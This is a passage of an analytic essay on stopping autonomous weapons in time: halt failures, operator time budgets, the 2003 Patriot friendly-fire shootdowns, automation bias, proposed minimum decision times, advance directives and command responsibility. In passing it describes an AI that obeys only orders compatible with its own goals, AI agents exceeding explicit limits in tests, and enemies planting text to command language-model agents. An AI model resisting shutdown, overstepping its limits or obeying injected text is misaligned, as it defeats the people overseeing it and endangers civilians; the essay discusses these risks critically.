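A cutoff can create a hazard by activating as well as by failing to activate. Engineers who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, look for four kinds of unsafe control action. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to AI systems and use a kill switch as an example. The table applies it to halting two different weapons.

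| Unsafe control action | Munition attacking a truck | Ship's gun defending against missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Halt not given when needed | Nobody aborts after the bus stops | The gun goes on firing as a friendly helicopter crosses its path |
| Halt given when not needed | A false alarm saves a launcher, which fires on a town that night | The supervisor takes an incoming missile for a friendly aircraft and stops the gun |
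| Halt at the wrong time | The munition swerves too late and hits the school instead | The order comes after the rounds have left the barrel |
| Halt for the wrong duration | The munition resumes while the bus is still there | The supervisor forgets to lift the halt before the next missile |

Suppose the ship's gun can reach missiles at 2 kilometres, and a missile approaches at 300 metres per second. The gun has less than 7 seconds to destroy it. A helicopter crosses the line of fire, and the supervisor rightly stops the gun. If she lifts the halt after 5 seconds, the gun has less than 2 seconds left. If she waits for radio confirmation that the helicopter is clear, the ship will probably have been hit by then. This example supports Barrett and colleagues' suggestion that errors of timing and duration may be especially hard to overcome because people and AI systems work at such different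 speeds.

The remedy is a narrower halt. The gun could hold fire only in the helicopter's direction and resume automatically once radar shows that the helicopter has passed. In the attack on the truck, by contrast, a paused weapon should wait for a person before it resumes. A standard abort signal could therefore have the same format for all weapons, but its effect would have to vary.

In their kill-switch example, Barrett and colleagues also consider an AI system that has its own goals and obeys orders only when they do not interfere with those goals. Current munitions' failures to stop can be explained without such goals. But the possibility is another reason to keep the cutoff where the agent cannot reach it, which takes little extra effort if designers already want protection against ordinary faults.

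In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the lawyers Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp propose that states require command pathways through which a person can override even weapons that normally operate without people. They assume that such weapons will usually make better and faster decisions than people, but want people to be able to intervene because rare situations may exceed what the software can handle. Their example is a Soviet officer who declined to report a false warning of incoming missiles that his computers had rated as highly reliable.

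Jensen and Sharp expect people to hesitate before overruling a machine that is usually right, so they want armed forces to encourage justified intervention. They also want to hold people responsible for unjustified interventions that make things worse. These aims conflict to some extent, because a supervisor who fears punishment for a wrong halt will hesitate longer. Jensen and Sharp reduce the conflict by excusing any intervention that was justifiable at the time, whatever its result. That would protect the Soviet officer even if the missiles had been real, provided he had good grounds for doubt.

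The rule should also depend on whether the person ordered an attack or a halt, since an order to attack needs more checking. Air defence is an exception, because a crew that wrongly halts may not get another chance to intercept. The crew needs to know before the missiles arrive which grounds for a halt its commanders will accept.

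## Is there time for a person to intervene?

Before anyone can order a halt, they must notice that something is wrong, understand it and decide what to do. Whether they can do this before it is too late to stop the weapon depends on the weapon's speed, the quality of the warning and how many other things need their attention.

### The time budget

Suppose a loitering munition is 1,000 metres from the truck, flying at 50 metres per second, when the first sign of an error appears on the operator's screen. It will arrive in 20 seconds and needs 2 seconds to turn away, so the order must reach it within 18 seconds. The operator's times below are invented.

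| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 2 |
| Understand it | 6 |
| Decide | 4 |
| Transmit the order | 1 |
| Total | 13 |

The halt succeeds with 5 seconds to spare. If a second munition raises an alert at the same moment and the same distance, the operator turns to it after dealing with the first. The first order travels while she reads the second alert, so the second order arrives after 12 + 12 + 1 = 25 seconds, 7 seconds too late.

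The alerts need not be simultaneous to cause trouble. With 5 seconds to spare, the operator misses her deadline if the previous alert came less than 7 seconds earlier. Suppose she supervises ten munitions, and each raises an alert about once every ten minutes, at random. That makes one alert a minute, and the chance that another arrived in the previous 7 seconds is

1 − e^(−7/60) ≈ 0.11.

She is busy only a fifth of the time but misses about one deadline in nine. With twenty munitions, she would miss at least one deadline in five. Most of the alerts that delay her would probably be false, for the reasons given in the section on detecting errors.

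At 300 metres per second, the munition covers the same 1,000 metres in about 3 seconds. If turning away still takes 2 seconds, the operator has little more than 1 second, which is less than she needs to notice the warning. To give her the full 13 seconds, the warning must come at a distance of

speed × (13 + 2) seconds,

which is 750 metres for the slow munition and 4,500 metres for the fast one. Training might save her a few seconds, but only earlier detection can make up that difference.

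The budget also allows too little time for hard cases. An operator can recognise a school bus at once but may need much longer to tell a crane from a launcher. If understanding takes 12 seconds instead of 6, the total rises to 19 seconds and even the single halt would come too late.

### How long real engagements allow

Published figures for the time a person has to intervene range from seconds to days, and some are disputed. The best-documented figure comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the inquiry into the aircraft's shooting down by an American Patriot battery over Kuwait in 2003. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. A policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) puts the time at less than ten seconds and cites Hawley's *Patriot Wars*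 (2017), but that report contains no such figure. The British figure is better because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides.

The intervals are shorter at sea. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that a ship's crew had between 9 and 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile fired by Yemen's Houthis. A month earlier, US officials told CNN that a Houthi cruise missile had come within a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* before the ship's close-in gun shot it down.

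The best-known figure for how long a person spends reviewing a target generated with AI is about 20 seconds. The Israeli magazine +972 reported it in April 2024, citing anonymous intelligence officers who described approving targets whom software had marked as militants in Gaza. The Israeli military disputes the account and says that analysts examine each target independently.

| Engagement | Interval | What it measures | Standing of the figure |
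|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile defence | About 1 minute | Time to decide, one case in 2003 | Official inquiry; ARI gives under 10 seconds |
| Ship's missile defence | 9 to 15 seconds | Time to decide | A commander's estimate |
| Close-in ship defence | About 5 seconds | Flight time over the last mile | Calculated, assuming 300 metres per second |
| Loitering munition | Minutes to hours, then seconds | Search, then final dive | Depends on the model and its link |
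| Planned air strike | Often hours or days | Planning before launch | General practice, not a measurement |
| Target list made with AI | About 20 seconds | Human check of one name | Anonymous officers; disputed |

In the defensive cases, an incoming missile sets the deadline. No comparable threat limited the check of each name on a list to 20 seconds. If the report is accurate, the organisation chose that pace and could have allowed more time by approving fewer targets or assigning more people to check them.

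### The Tornado

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, traces this mode to Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war almost any risk of a mistaken shot would have been acceptable. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

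That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to direct every step. The Army was impressed, but in 1992 Hawley drafted a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode. He recalls that nobody acted on it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen instantly.

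The Ministry of Defence summary lists eight contributory factors. Several of them concern what the crew could see and what they had learned to expect:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world. It was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The airmen had a procedure for flying without it, but did not know that they needed to use it.
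- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, so they lacked the wider picture of who was in the air.
- The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms.

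The inquiry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery's crew were working apart from their headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.

A minute is nearly five times what the operator in the time budget needed, so lack of time alone does not explain the crew's failure. All the evidence they had supported the same conclusion, and spending a minute rechecking it would not have helped. Waiting might still have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the same delay could have killed the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

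US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry is more useful because it also found fault with the rules. The two findings are compatible, since the crew could have followed faulty rules correctly.

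### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

This safeguard failed within two weeks. Hawley reports that radar interference produced a false track, which the system misidentified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode with a target already selected, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near where the missile should have been, detected a US Navy F/A-18 there and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

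The officer either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. The design made the mistake easy, because one command both prepared the launcher and released the missile. Separate commands would have preserved the second look before release. More time would have made little difference, because the officer did not think he had decided to fire yet.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Three posts that rely on similar radars and the same software can make the same mistake, as neural networks trained on the same photographs can, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

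Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, so there was still time to intervene after launch. The Army's board of inquiry held that there had been enough evidence to abort, and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army had taught them to do, and he doubts that they knew they had engaged an aircraft. The board may be right about the evidence, but operators are unlikely to abort if they have been trained to trust the classification and have no reason to look for a mistake.

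### The record, and what the Army changed

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, judged that eight of the nine missile engagements were successful and the ninth probably was, and no attacking missile did any damage.

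The same board explains how such a good system could have such a bad rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and about 60 Patriot units were watching them. Friendly aircraft may have appeared on Patriot radars millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen. The largely automatic procedure was suited to a heavy missile attack, but no such attack came. The board recommended that operators be more involved and have more control.

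Hawley writes that earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that operators' training did not cover this. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills" and concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a lethal system. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in important posts. The general who ran the Army's air defence school asked how to keep people vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

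The first change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Waiting for approval left too little time to intercept most ballistic missiles, so the change effectively removed Patriot from the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop.

Later changes were more measured. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists revised tactics, better classification software and satellite radios that connect battalions to higher headquarters. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews to question the system's labels. By 2017, however, Hawley found that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar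 mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still held the authority to fire.

Ding (2024) puts more weight on decisions that senior procurement officials and contractors made years earlier, during software development. Ding studied four cases, including the Patriot shootdowns and the *Vincennes*, and does not deny that operators erred. Hawley partly agrees. He describes weapons development as a waterfall, in which designers fix the requirements first and test how people cope with the system when it is too late to change much. If so, the Army could have lengthened its training courses and still left crews with a launcher that could fire on a "ready" command.

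Crews at sea face the same problem. On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to a Central Command statement quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A second jet narrowly escaped another of the ship's missiles, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The carrier group had been in the Red Sea for a week. It had launched its first strikes only hours before the shoot-down, and the Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

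### What people do with the time they have

Experiments on automation bias suggest that extra seconds help only if people use them to check the machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task and watch a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid, usually right, that pointed out events needing a response. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it missed, while students without one noticed 97 percent of them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

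The students had no experience of the work and nothing was at stake, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a missile crew would perform. But computers can mislead professionals too. A 2012 review of decision aids in health care by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt combined several studies and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. That effect is much smaller than the one among Skitka's students, and a force with experienced, well-trained crews might hope to be closer to the lower figure.

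A second problem is that a person may supervise less well when responsible for more weapons. In *Developing operator capacity estimates for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain gave 42 US Navy personnel a simulation in which each person controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. People with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

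This result does not justify giving every operator 12 weapons. The missiles in the simulation largely flew themselves, and redirecting one is a different task from stopping an attack in its last seconds. In the time budget, the operator was busy only 20 percent of the time but still missed one deadline in nine because the deadlines were so short. The safe number of weapons per person depends on how long each alert can wait and whether two weapons are likely to reach their targets together, which makes a swarm that attacks all at once the worst case.

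### A five-second minimum

Definitions of human control often mention time without saying how much. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), for example, describes human control as the ability to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made it necessary, provided that Congress was notified, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

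ARI argues that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that they gain little after about 7. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on combat identification. The driving study is weak support for a rule about weapons, because a driver has to grasp where the other cars are, while an operator has to judge whether a vehicle is a lawful target and whether the attack would harm too many civilians, and may need to ask someone else.

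The paper's 5-second minimum is also in tension with its claim that an operator with 10 seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation, so that it makes no practical difference whether the system is in manual or automatic mode. If that is true, 5 seconds cannot be enough either. ARI answers that the minimum is necessary for judgement but does not guarantee it, and that operators also need training and good displays. This is fair, but the paper then needs a better reason for choosing 5 seconds over 7 or 15.

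For some defensive weapons, 5 seconds is too long. A missile at 300 metres per second covers 1,500 metres in that time, which is most of a close-in gun's effective range. The exemption deals with this, but it would probably also cover Patriot, whose shootdowns are among ARI's main evidence that supervision fails. Even if the rule had applied to Patriot, it would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew already had about a minute.

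The rule also would not cover AI-made target lists, because a person approves those targets and so the engagement is not autonomous. Even if the rule did apply, the disputed 20 seconds would satisfy it, since that is four times the proposed minimum.

ARI's proposal would matter most for weapons that attack out of contact with their operators. No one can intervene after a munition like the Harpy is launched, so each use would need a waiver. ARI intends this, because it wants people to have to justify removing human approval rather than keeping it. That is the best argument for the proposal, and it does not depend on the number of seconds. But the text should specify what happens if the operator does nothing. A weapon that fires after five seconds without a veto would satisfy a requirement for delay, yet its operator would only be "on the loop", able to veto an attack but not required to approve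 it. ARI says it wants approval to be the norm, so a statute should explicitly require it.

### The case for speed

The military argument for acting faster than people can decide is strongest in defence. Hawley, who criticises Patriot, accepts that a high level of automation is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together. If ten missiles were due within a minute, the operator in the time budget could deal with four, and her caution about the other six would not protect anyone. More operators could share the work, but they would have to avoid engaging the same targets. Hawley also warns of operators who trust the machine too little and stop it from firing when they should let it.

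Slow approval can also lead to deaths. If Iraq had fired more missiles after the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without approval, people on the ground might have died because a rule meant to protect aircrews made the units wait too long.

Attackers can also argue that they have too little time to wait for a person. A rocket launcher may fire and drive off within minutes, and if it escapes, it can strike again. A faster process can also protect civilians, because fewer people can walk into the area between the last look at the target and the impact. An enemy who automates puts pressure on everyone else to do the same. The Pentagon expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and increase the tempo of operations, according to its revised targeting doctrine as quoted by NDTV.

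Machines may make better plans as well as faster ones. Since 2025 the US Air Force has run trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to targets, work on simulated problems with and without AI. In one trial, the Air Force says, software produced recommendations up to 90 percent faster than people. The people took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable, compared with 97 percent for the best software. If those figures are right, even an officer who approved every plan from the best software would have approved only 3 unviable plans in 100, while unaided teams would have produced 52.

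Those figures need independent confirmation, because the Air Force both ran the trial and announced the results. The 97 percent is also the score of the best product tested. After an earlier trial in the series, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software had generated more plans in less time but that not all of them were viable. Even a viable plan can still be unlawful, for example if it sends a suitable aircraft and bomb to the wrong building. The error rates also do not measure how often the battle managers noticed a bad recommendation, and they must notice one before they can halt it.

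### Strikes that can wait

Speed is a much weaker reason to remove the person when the target is stationary. ARI quotes Paul Scharre, who argued in 2016 that in many applications a person can stay in the loop without much delay, because they need only authorise the target while the weapon steers itself. Suppose that finding a target, planning the attack and flying the weapon there takes 29 minutes, and that a person's approval takes 1 minute. Removing the approval would shorten the process by only about 3 percent, so an army that needs to act faster would do better to shorten the other steps.

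This reply does not fully answer the argument from volume. For an army with 1,000 proposed targets a day, the total work of checking them matters more than the delay to each one. At one minute each, the checks take about 17 hours, or roughly a working day for two people. At ten minutes each, they take about 167 hours, or a working day for about 21 people. That is a lot of work, but a large armed force can assign more staff to it, whereas more staff would not help with a missile 9 seconds away. If the army has too few people to check 1,000 targets properly, it can attack fewer.

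Commanders risk applying the habits of missile defence to strikes that allow plenty of time. The doctrine's suggestion that the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems is plausible for a ship under attack, but it is no reason to hurry the approval of a strike on a building.

The February 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, is often cited in this debate. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the strike killed an estimated 120 children, NDTV reports. The Pentagon has not yet published its findings, so it would be wrong to present the strike as proof that AI failed or that operators had too little time.

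Some targeting experts hope more automation could prevent such mistakes. Software could compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any discrepancy for a person to review. For a fixed target, a force could run that check before launching a weapon, when a halt would only delay the strike while someone looked again.

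## Can commanders set the limits in advance, and who then answers for the result?

If nobody has time to stop a weapon in flight, a commander can try to make the difficult decisions before launch. SYNTHComm's later version encodes the commander's intent in software. Other proposals would have the commander sign a document, or assign the machine a mission as if it were a subordinate. All of these approaches make it harder to decide who answers for a wrong strike, because the person who made the important choices may not be monitoring the weapon when it happens.

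### Directives modelled on medicine

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous systems, modelled on advance care directives in medicine. In an advance care directive, a patient sets out which treatments to give or withhold if they can no longer decide for themselves. These directives emerged in the 1970s, when patients wanted to refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, leaves the legal form of advance control directives to lawyers.

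An advance control directive would cover periods when people cannot usefully intervene. A cyber defence may act too fast for anyone to follow, while an underwater vehicle may do so little for so long that its supervisor stops paying attention. Devitt proposes that commanders rehearse both in simulation at a human pace, with the cyber defence slowed down and the underwater voyage sped up.

The commander would prepare the directive with a team of lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators, and would sign it. She would need to know the system in detail. More senior commanders would receive a summary, and Devitt suggests that they accept ultimate responsibility for using the system. The directive would describe the system's weaknesses, the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk and the records the system must keep. It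 would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised.

Devitt's examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. The chapter argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should state why and what the weapon may do, but it does not argue that any such weapon is justified. The directive should also cover inaction, such as whether a surveillance vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat.

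The chapter's main text says little about when a directive lapses. A directive applies for "a specified temporal period" without human contact, and the system hands over its records when contact resumes. The text gives no rule for a directive whose reasons disappear before the period ends. This gap matters less in medicine, because doctors and relatives interpret a care directive at the bedside and can see when it doesn't fit. With a control directive, the machine compares the situation with the scenarios it was given.

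Devitt admits that care directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the plan. Devitt replies that people can limit a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine cannot deviate from what they authorised. That is reasonable for a torpedo with a fixed program but not for an AI agent, because agents have exceeded explicit limits in tests.

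The analogy is also weak because a patient accepts risks to their own body, whereas a commander imposes them on civilians who haven't consented. Devitt points out that the commander also risks prosecution and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused wrongful harm. These risks give her a reason to be careful, but they don't replace the civilians' consent.

### From human control to human command

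The phrase "meaningful human control" has appeared in much of the debate about autonomous weapons. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, define it as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They object that such control requires a communications link, which an enemy can attack, and that it wastes the speed that makes autonomy useful. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", a term they take from Devitt but use differently.

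The model for these proposals is mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. Devitt's directive would authorise well-defined actions for a range of scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues would give the machine the commander's intent and let it choose its own actions within set bounds. The machine could also divide the mission and delegate parts of it to other machines.

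In a fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5 percent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify her and recommend what to do. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 percent, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves when the vehicle is already partway round.

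Hepworth and colleagues think a good human subordinate would do the same, and they are probably right, since waiting might have killed the soldier. But the vehicle was not attacking anyone. A weapon that followed the same rule could relax its limits just when nobody could object, and approval afterwards would not undo a strike. Weapons should follow the opposite rule, so that losing contact reduces what they may do.

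The paper also concludes that machines can meet five of the six most common principles of mission command, all except mutual trust. Robert Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" for four of those five. The paper's more favourable answers rest partly on the fictional mission, which shows that the idea is coherent but not that any existing machine could carry it out. One of the five is risk acceptance, and although a machine can calculate a risk, a commander who accepts one also agrees to answer for what happens.

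### Turning an order into limits

A commander might give the order "stop vehicles crossing the bridge, spare civilians". Before a loitering munition can carry out this order without a communications link, the staff must turn it into limits that software can check.

| Type of limit | Limit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The bridge and 600 metres of road on the enemy's side | A column that crosses at a ford upstream |
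| Time | 02:00 to 04:00, during a curfew | The curfew ends early |
| Target type | Tanks and armoured carriers driving towards the bridge | Lorries full of ammunition; a crew trying to surrender |
| Acceptable risk | At most a 10 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle; no attack with a person on foot within 50 metres | People asleep in a house beside the road |
| Conditions for stopping | Three attacks made; position uncertain; more than 10 civilian vehicles in half an hour | A ceasefire |

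The time limit does much of the work. Suppose that in tests the software mistook civilian vehicles for armoured ones 1 percent of the time. If n civilian vehicles pass and the errors are independent, the chance that the munition attacks at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Between 02:00 and 04:00, when 6 vehicles usually pass, the chance of a mistake is about 6 percent, which is within the limit. A mistake is almost certain over two hours of the afternoon, when 600 pass.

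Limits can also allow for some surprises. If fighting nearby sends 50 civilian vehicles towards the bridge at 03:00, the chance of a mistake rises to about 40 percent. The limit in the last row of the table would stop the attacks after the eleventh vehicle, which keeps the chance to about 10 percent. But this assumes that the software recognises most of the vehicles as civilian. If the families flee on tractors with trailers, and the software consistently mistakes these for armoured carriers, it will attack them and won't count them towards the limit.

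### What the limits lose

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone (2026) explains why it is hard to give machines orders in ordinary language. Many words have several meanings, and speakers rely on context to show which one they mean. In a programming language, each expression has one meaning and the programmer must supply everything the computer needs. Armies have moved their own language in that direction by standardising the format of orders and having soldiers repeat them back. But even a formal order relies on intentions, such as avoiding casualties, that nobody states because everyone has had the same training.

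In the bridge order, "stop" could mean block, turn back or destroy. "Vehicles" could include ambulances, and "spare civilians" could forbid any risk to them or only avoidable risk. The commander may also want the bridge intact for her own troops next week. A lieutenant would know most of this or ask, and might carry out the order by parking a lorry across the road. The munition can only strike or not strike, so when the staff chose it, they turned "stop" into "destroy" before they had written any limits.

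According to Freestone, an AI agent that accepts orders in plain words merely moves the problem, because the intent can be lost when the agent turns those words into commands for other software. Language models also receive instructions and data in the same form, so an enemy who can place text where the agent will read it may be able to give it orders. Freestone advises against using such systems for tasks that involve a high level of trust or autonomous decisions.

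Freestone discusses two partial remedies. An army could accept orders only in a fixed format, which is more precise than plain language but much less flexible. Or it could require a back brief, in which the system restates the order in its own words before acting. This takes time and does not guarantee that the system will do what it has described. It would still be useful at the bridge, where a back brief that began with "destroy armoured vehicles" would show the commander how her order had changed.

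More precise language would not solve the whole problem, though, because the limits in the table are fairly precise and still leave out everything in its last column.

### When the facts change after launch

Limits set in advance, like the preset cutoffs described earlier, work even when communications are jammed and however fast the engagement moves. A team that includes lawyers can also draft them without the time pressure of an incoming attack.

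The main weakness of limits set in advance is that proportionality depends on facts that can change after launch, including the military advantage of a strike. Suppose that at 02:10 a friendly battalion is retreating on the near side of the bridge while a family sleeps in the house beside the road. Each tank the munition destroys could save many soldiers. By 03:00 the battalion has gone, but the family is still there. A strike that was proportionate at 02:10 may now be excessive, although the munition's camera shows the same scene. Better recognition software would not help, because the change in military advantage does not appear in the camera's images.

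The law leaves this assessment to the commander and holds her to the standard of a "reasonable military commander", as Devitt notes. She can make the assessment in advance, but then it has to hold for every strike the munition might carry out before 04:00. One of Devitt's examples suggests how difficult this is. At the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Devitt concludes that commanders and autonomous systems both need to be agile. But under a directive, the system carries out predetermined plans, and the commander who could change them is out of contact.

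Defenders can reply that directives should cover only narrow missions and should expire quickly. Devitt's less controversial examples have settings that people can predict fairly well, with less chance of unintended harm. Expiry helps in a measurable way. Suppose that something that would change the commander's mind happens at the bridge once every ten hours on average, at random. The chance that it happens during a two-hour mission is

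1 − e^(−2/10) ≈ 0.18.

If the commander's authority lasts only 15 minutes, the chance falls to about 2.5 percent. But she needs a working link to renew it, and if the enemy jams the link, the munition must stop. Short-lived authority therefore loses much of the benefit of setting limits in advance. For a bridge near a town, she would have to renew it so often that she would in effect be supervising the munition live.

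### Command responsibility

Commanders are liable for crimes they order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be liable for crimes they did not order, if a prosecutor proves three things:

- Effective control. The commander had a real ability to prevent or punish the crimes of the subordinates who committed them.
- Knowledge. She knew about the crimes, or should have known.
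- Failure to prevent or punish. She did not take the necessary and reasonable measures within her power.

In 2021 Miller, a US Army lawyer, used this doctrine in *Command Responsibility* to argue that meaningful human control should mean the control a commander needs to command responsibly. Commanders do not control every pull of a trigger, and their legal duties concern the operation as a whole. An autonomous weapon must therefore at least let its commander understand what it can and cannot do, limit where and when it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected.

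How much more control a commander needs depends on where she uses the weapon. Miller imagines an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander might lawfully use it on roads far from towns, at quiet times and behind roadblocks that keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she may have to mark areas it must not fire on, and in the town's streets a person may have to supervise it.

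If a mission needs supervision, the commander must also be able to set the weapon in advance to stop attacking if it loses contact. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, which Miller quotes, similarly barred semi-autonomous weapons that lost communications from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The evacuation vehicle, by contrast, gave itself more freedom after losing contact.

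The limits at the bridge meet Miller's requirement on time and place. The requirement to investigate is harder to meet, because explanations of what a neural network did can be wrong. Miller accepts that if investigators cannot find out why a weapon made an unforeseen decision, commanders must severely restrict its use or give it up.

Miller's approach is difficult to apply as law because command responsibility concerns crimes committed by subordinates, and a munition has no intent and so cannot commit one. Nobody can punish a munition either, which is one reason Freestone thinks machines do not belong in a system of ranks. If no person committed a crime, a court may find that the commander had none to prevent. Miller's three requirements are still a good guide for designers, but they may not be enough to convict anyone.

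### One wrong strike and three people

At 03:20 the munition destroys a tractor pulling a trailer with a family in it. The obvious people to blame are a designer, the commander who set the limits and a supervisor with a halt button. These three correspond to SYNTHComm's three groups of overseers.

Command responsibility does not apply to the designer, a civilian engineer, because she has no control over the soldiers who launched the munition. This is true even if she hid a test in which the software misread one tractor in five, although other laws, such as those on fraud or negligence, might apply. Devitt mentions a proposed Australian rule for self-driving cars that would make the software's maker liable for accidents while the autopilot is driving. But Devitt thinks war is different, because applying force is a political act that must remain tied to specific people in the chain of command.

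The commander had control over the crew and set the limits, so her case depends mostly on what she knew. If the test report listed tractors among the common errors and she knew that local farmers were fleeing, she should have foreseen the mistake. If her superiors gave her a false error rate, they may be at fault, though Miller would still hold her liable if she had reason to know the rate was false. If nobody could have foreseen the error, she probably committed no crime. She must still report the strike and make sure someone investigates it. If she sends another munition to the bridge the next night without doing so, she could be liable for what it does.

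Suppose the link was working after all, and the supervisor saw the tractor 3 seconds before impact but needed about 13 to halt the attack. She couldn't have prevented the strike even with a button to halt it, and she commanded nobody, so the law should not blame her. In practice, though, she is the easiest person to blame. Devitt calls someone in this position a "cooked apple", a sane and competent soldier whose diminished role in a complex system has taken away the awareness and ability to act that responsibility requires. Another term is "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The officer whom the Army's board wanted to reprimand for the F/A-18 shootdown is arguably an example.

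A directive could protect the supervisor by stating how many seconds she is likely to have. If that is too little time to intervene, the directive should not count her as a safeguard, and the commander who signs it should answer for the decision to go ahead without one.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some experts think existing law is sufficient. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, has described a case that seems to be an exception. A commander sets every reasonable limit on a well-tested weapon and uses it for its intended purpose, but it does something nobody could have foreseen. The commander is not liable because she had no reason to know that it would.

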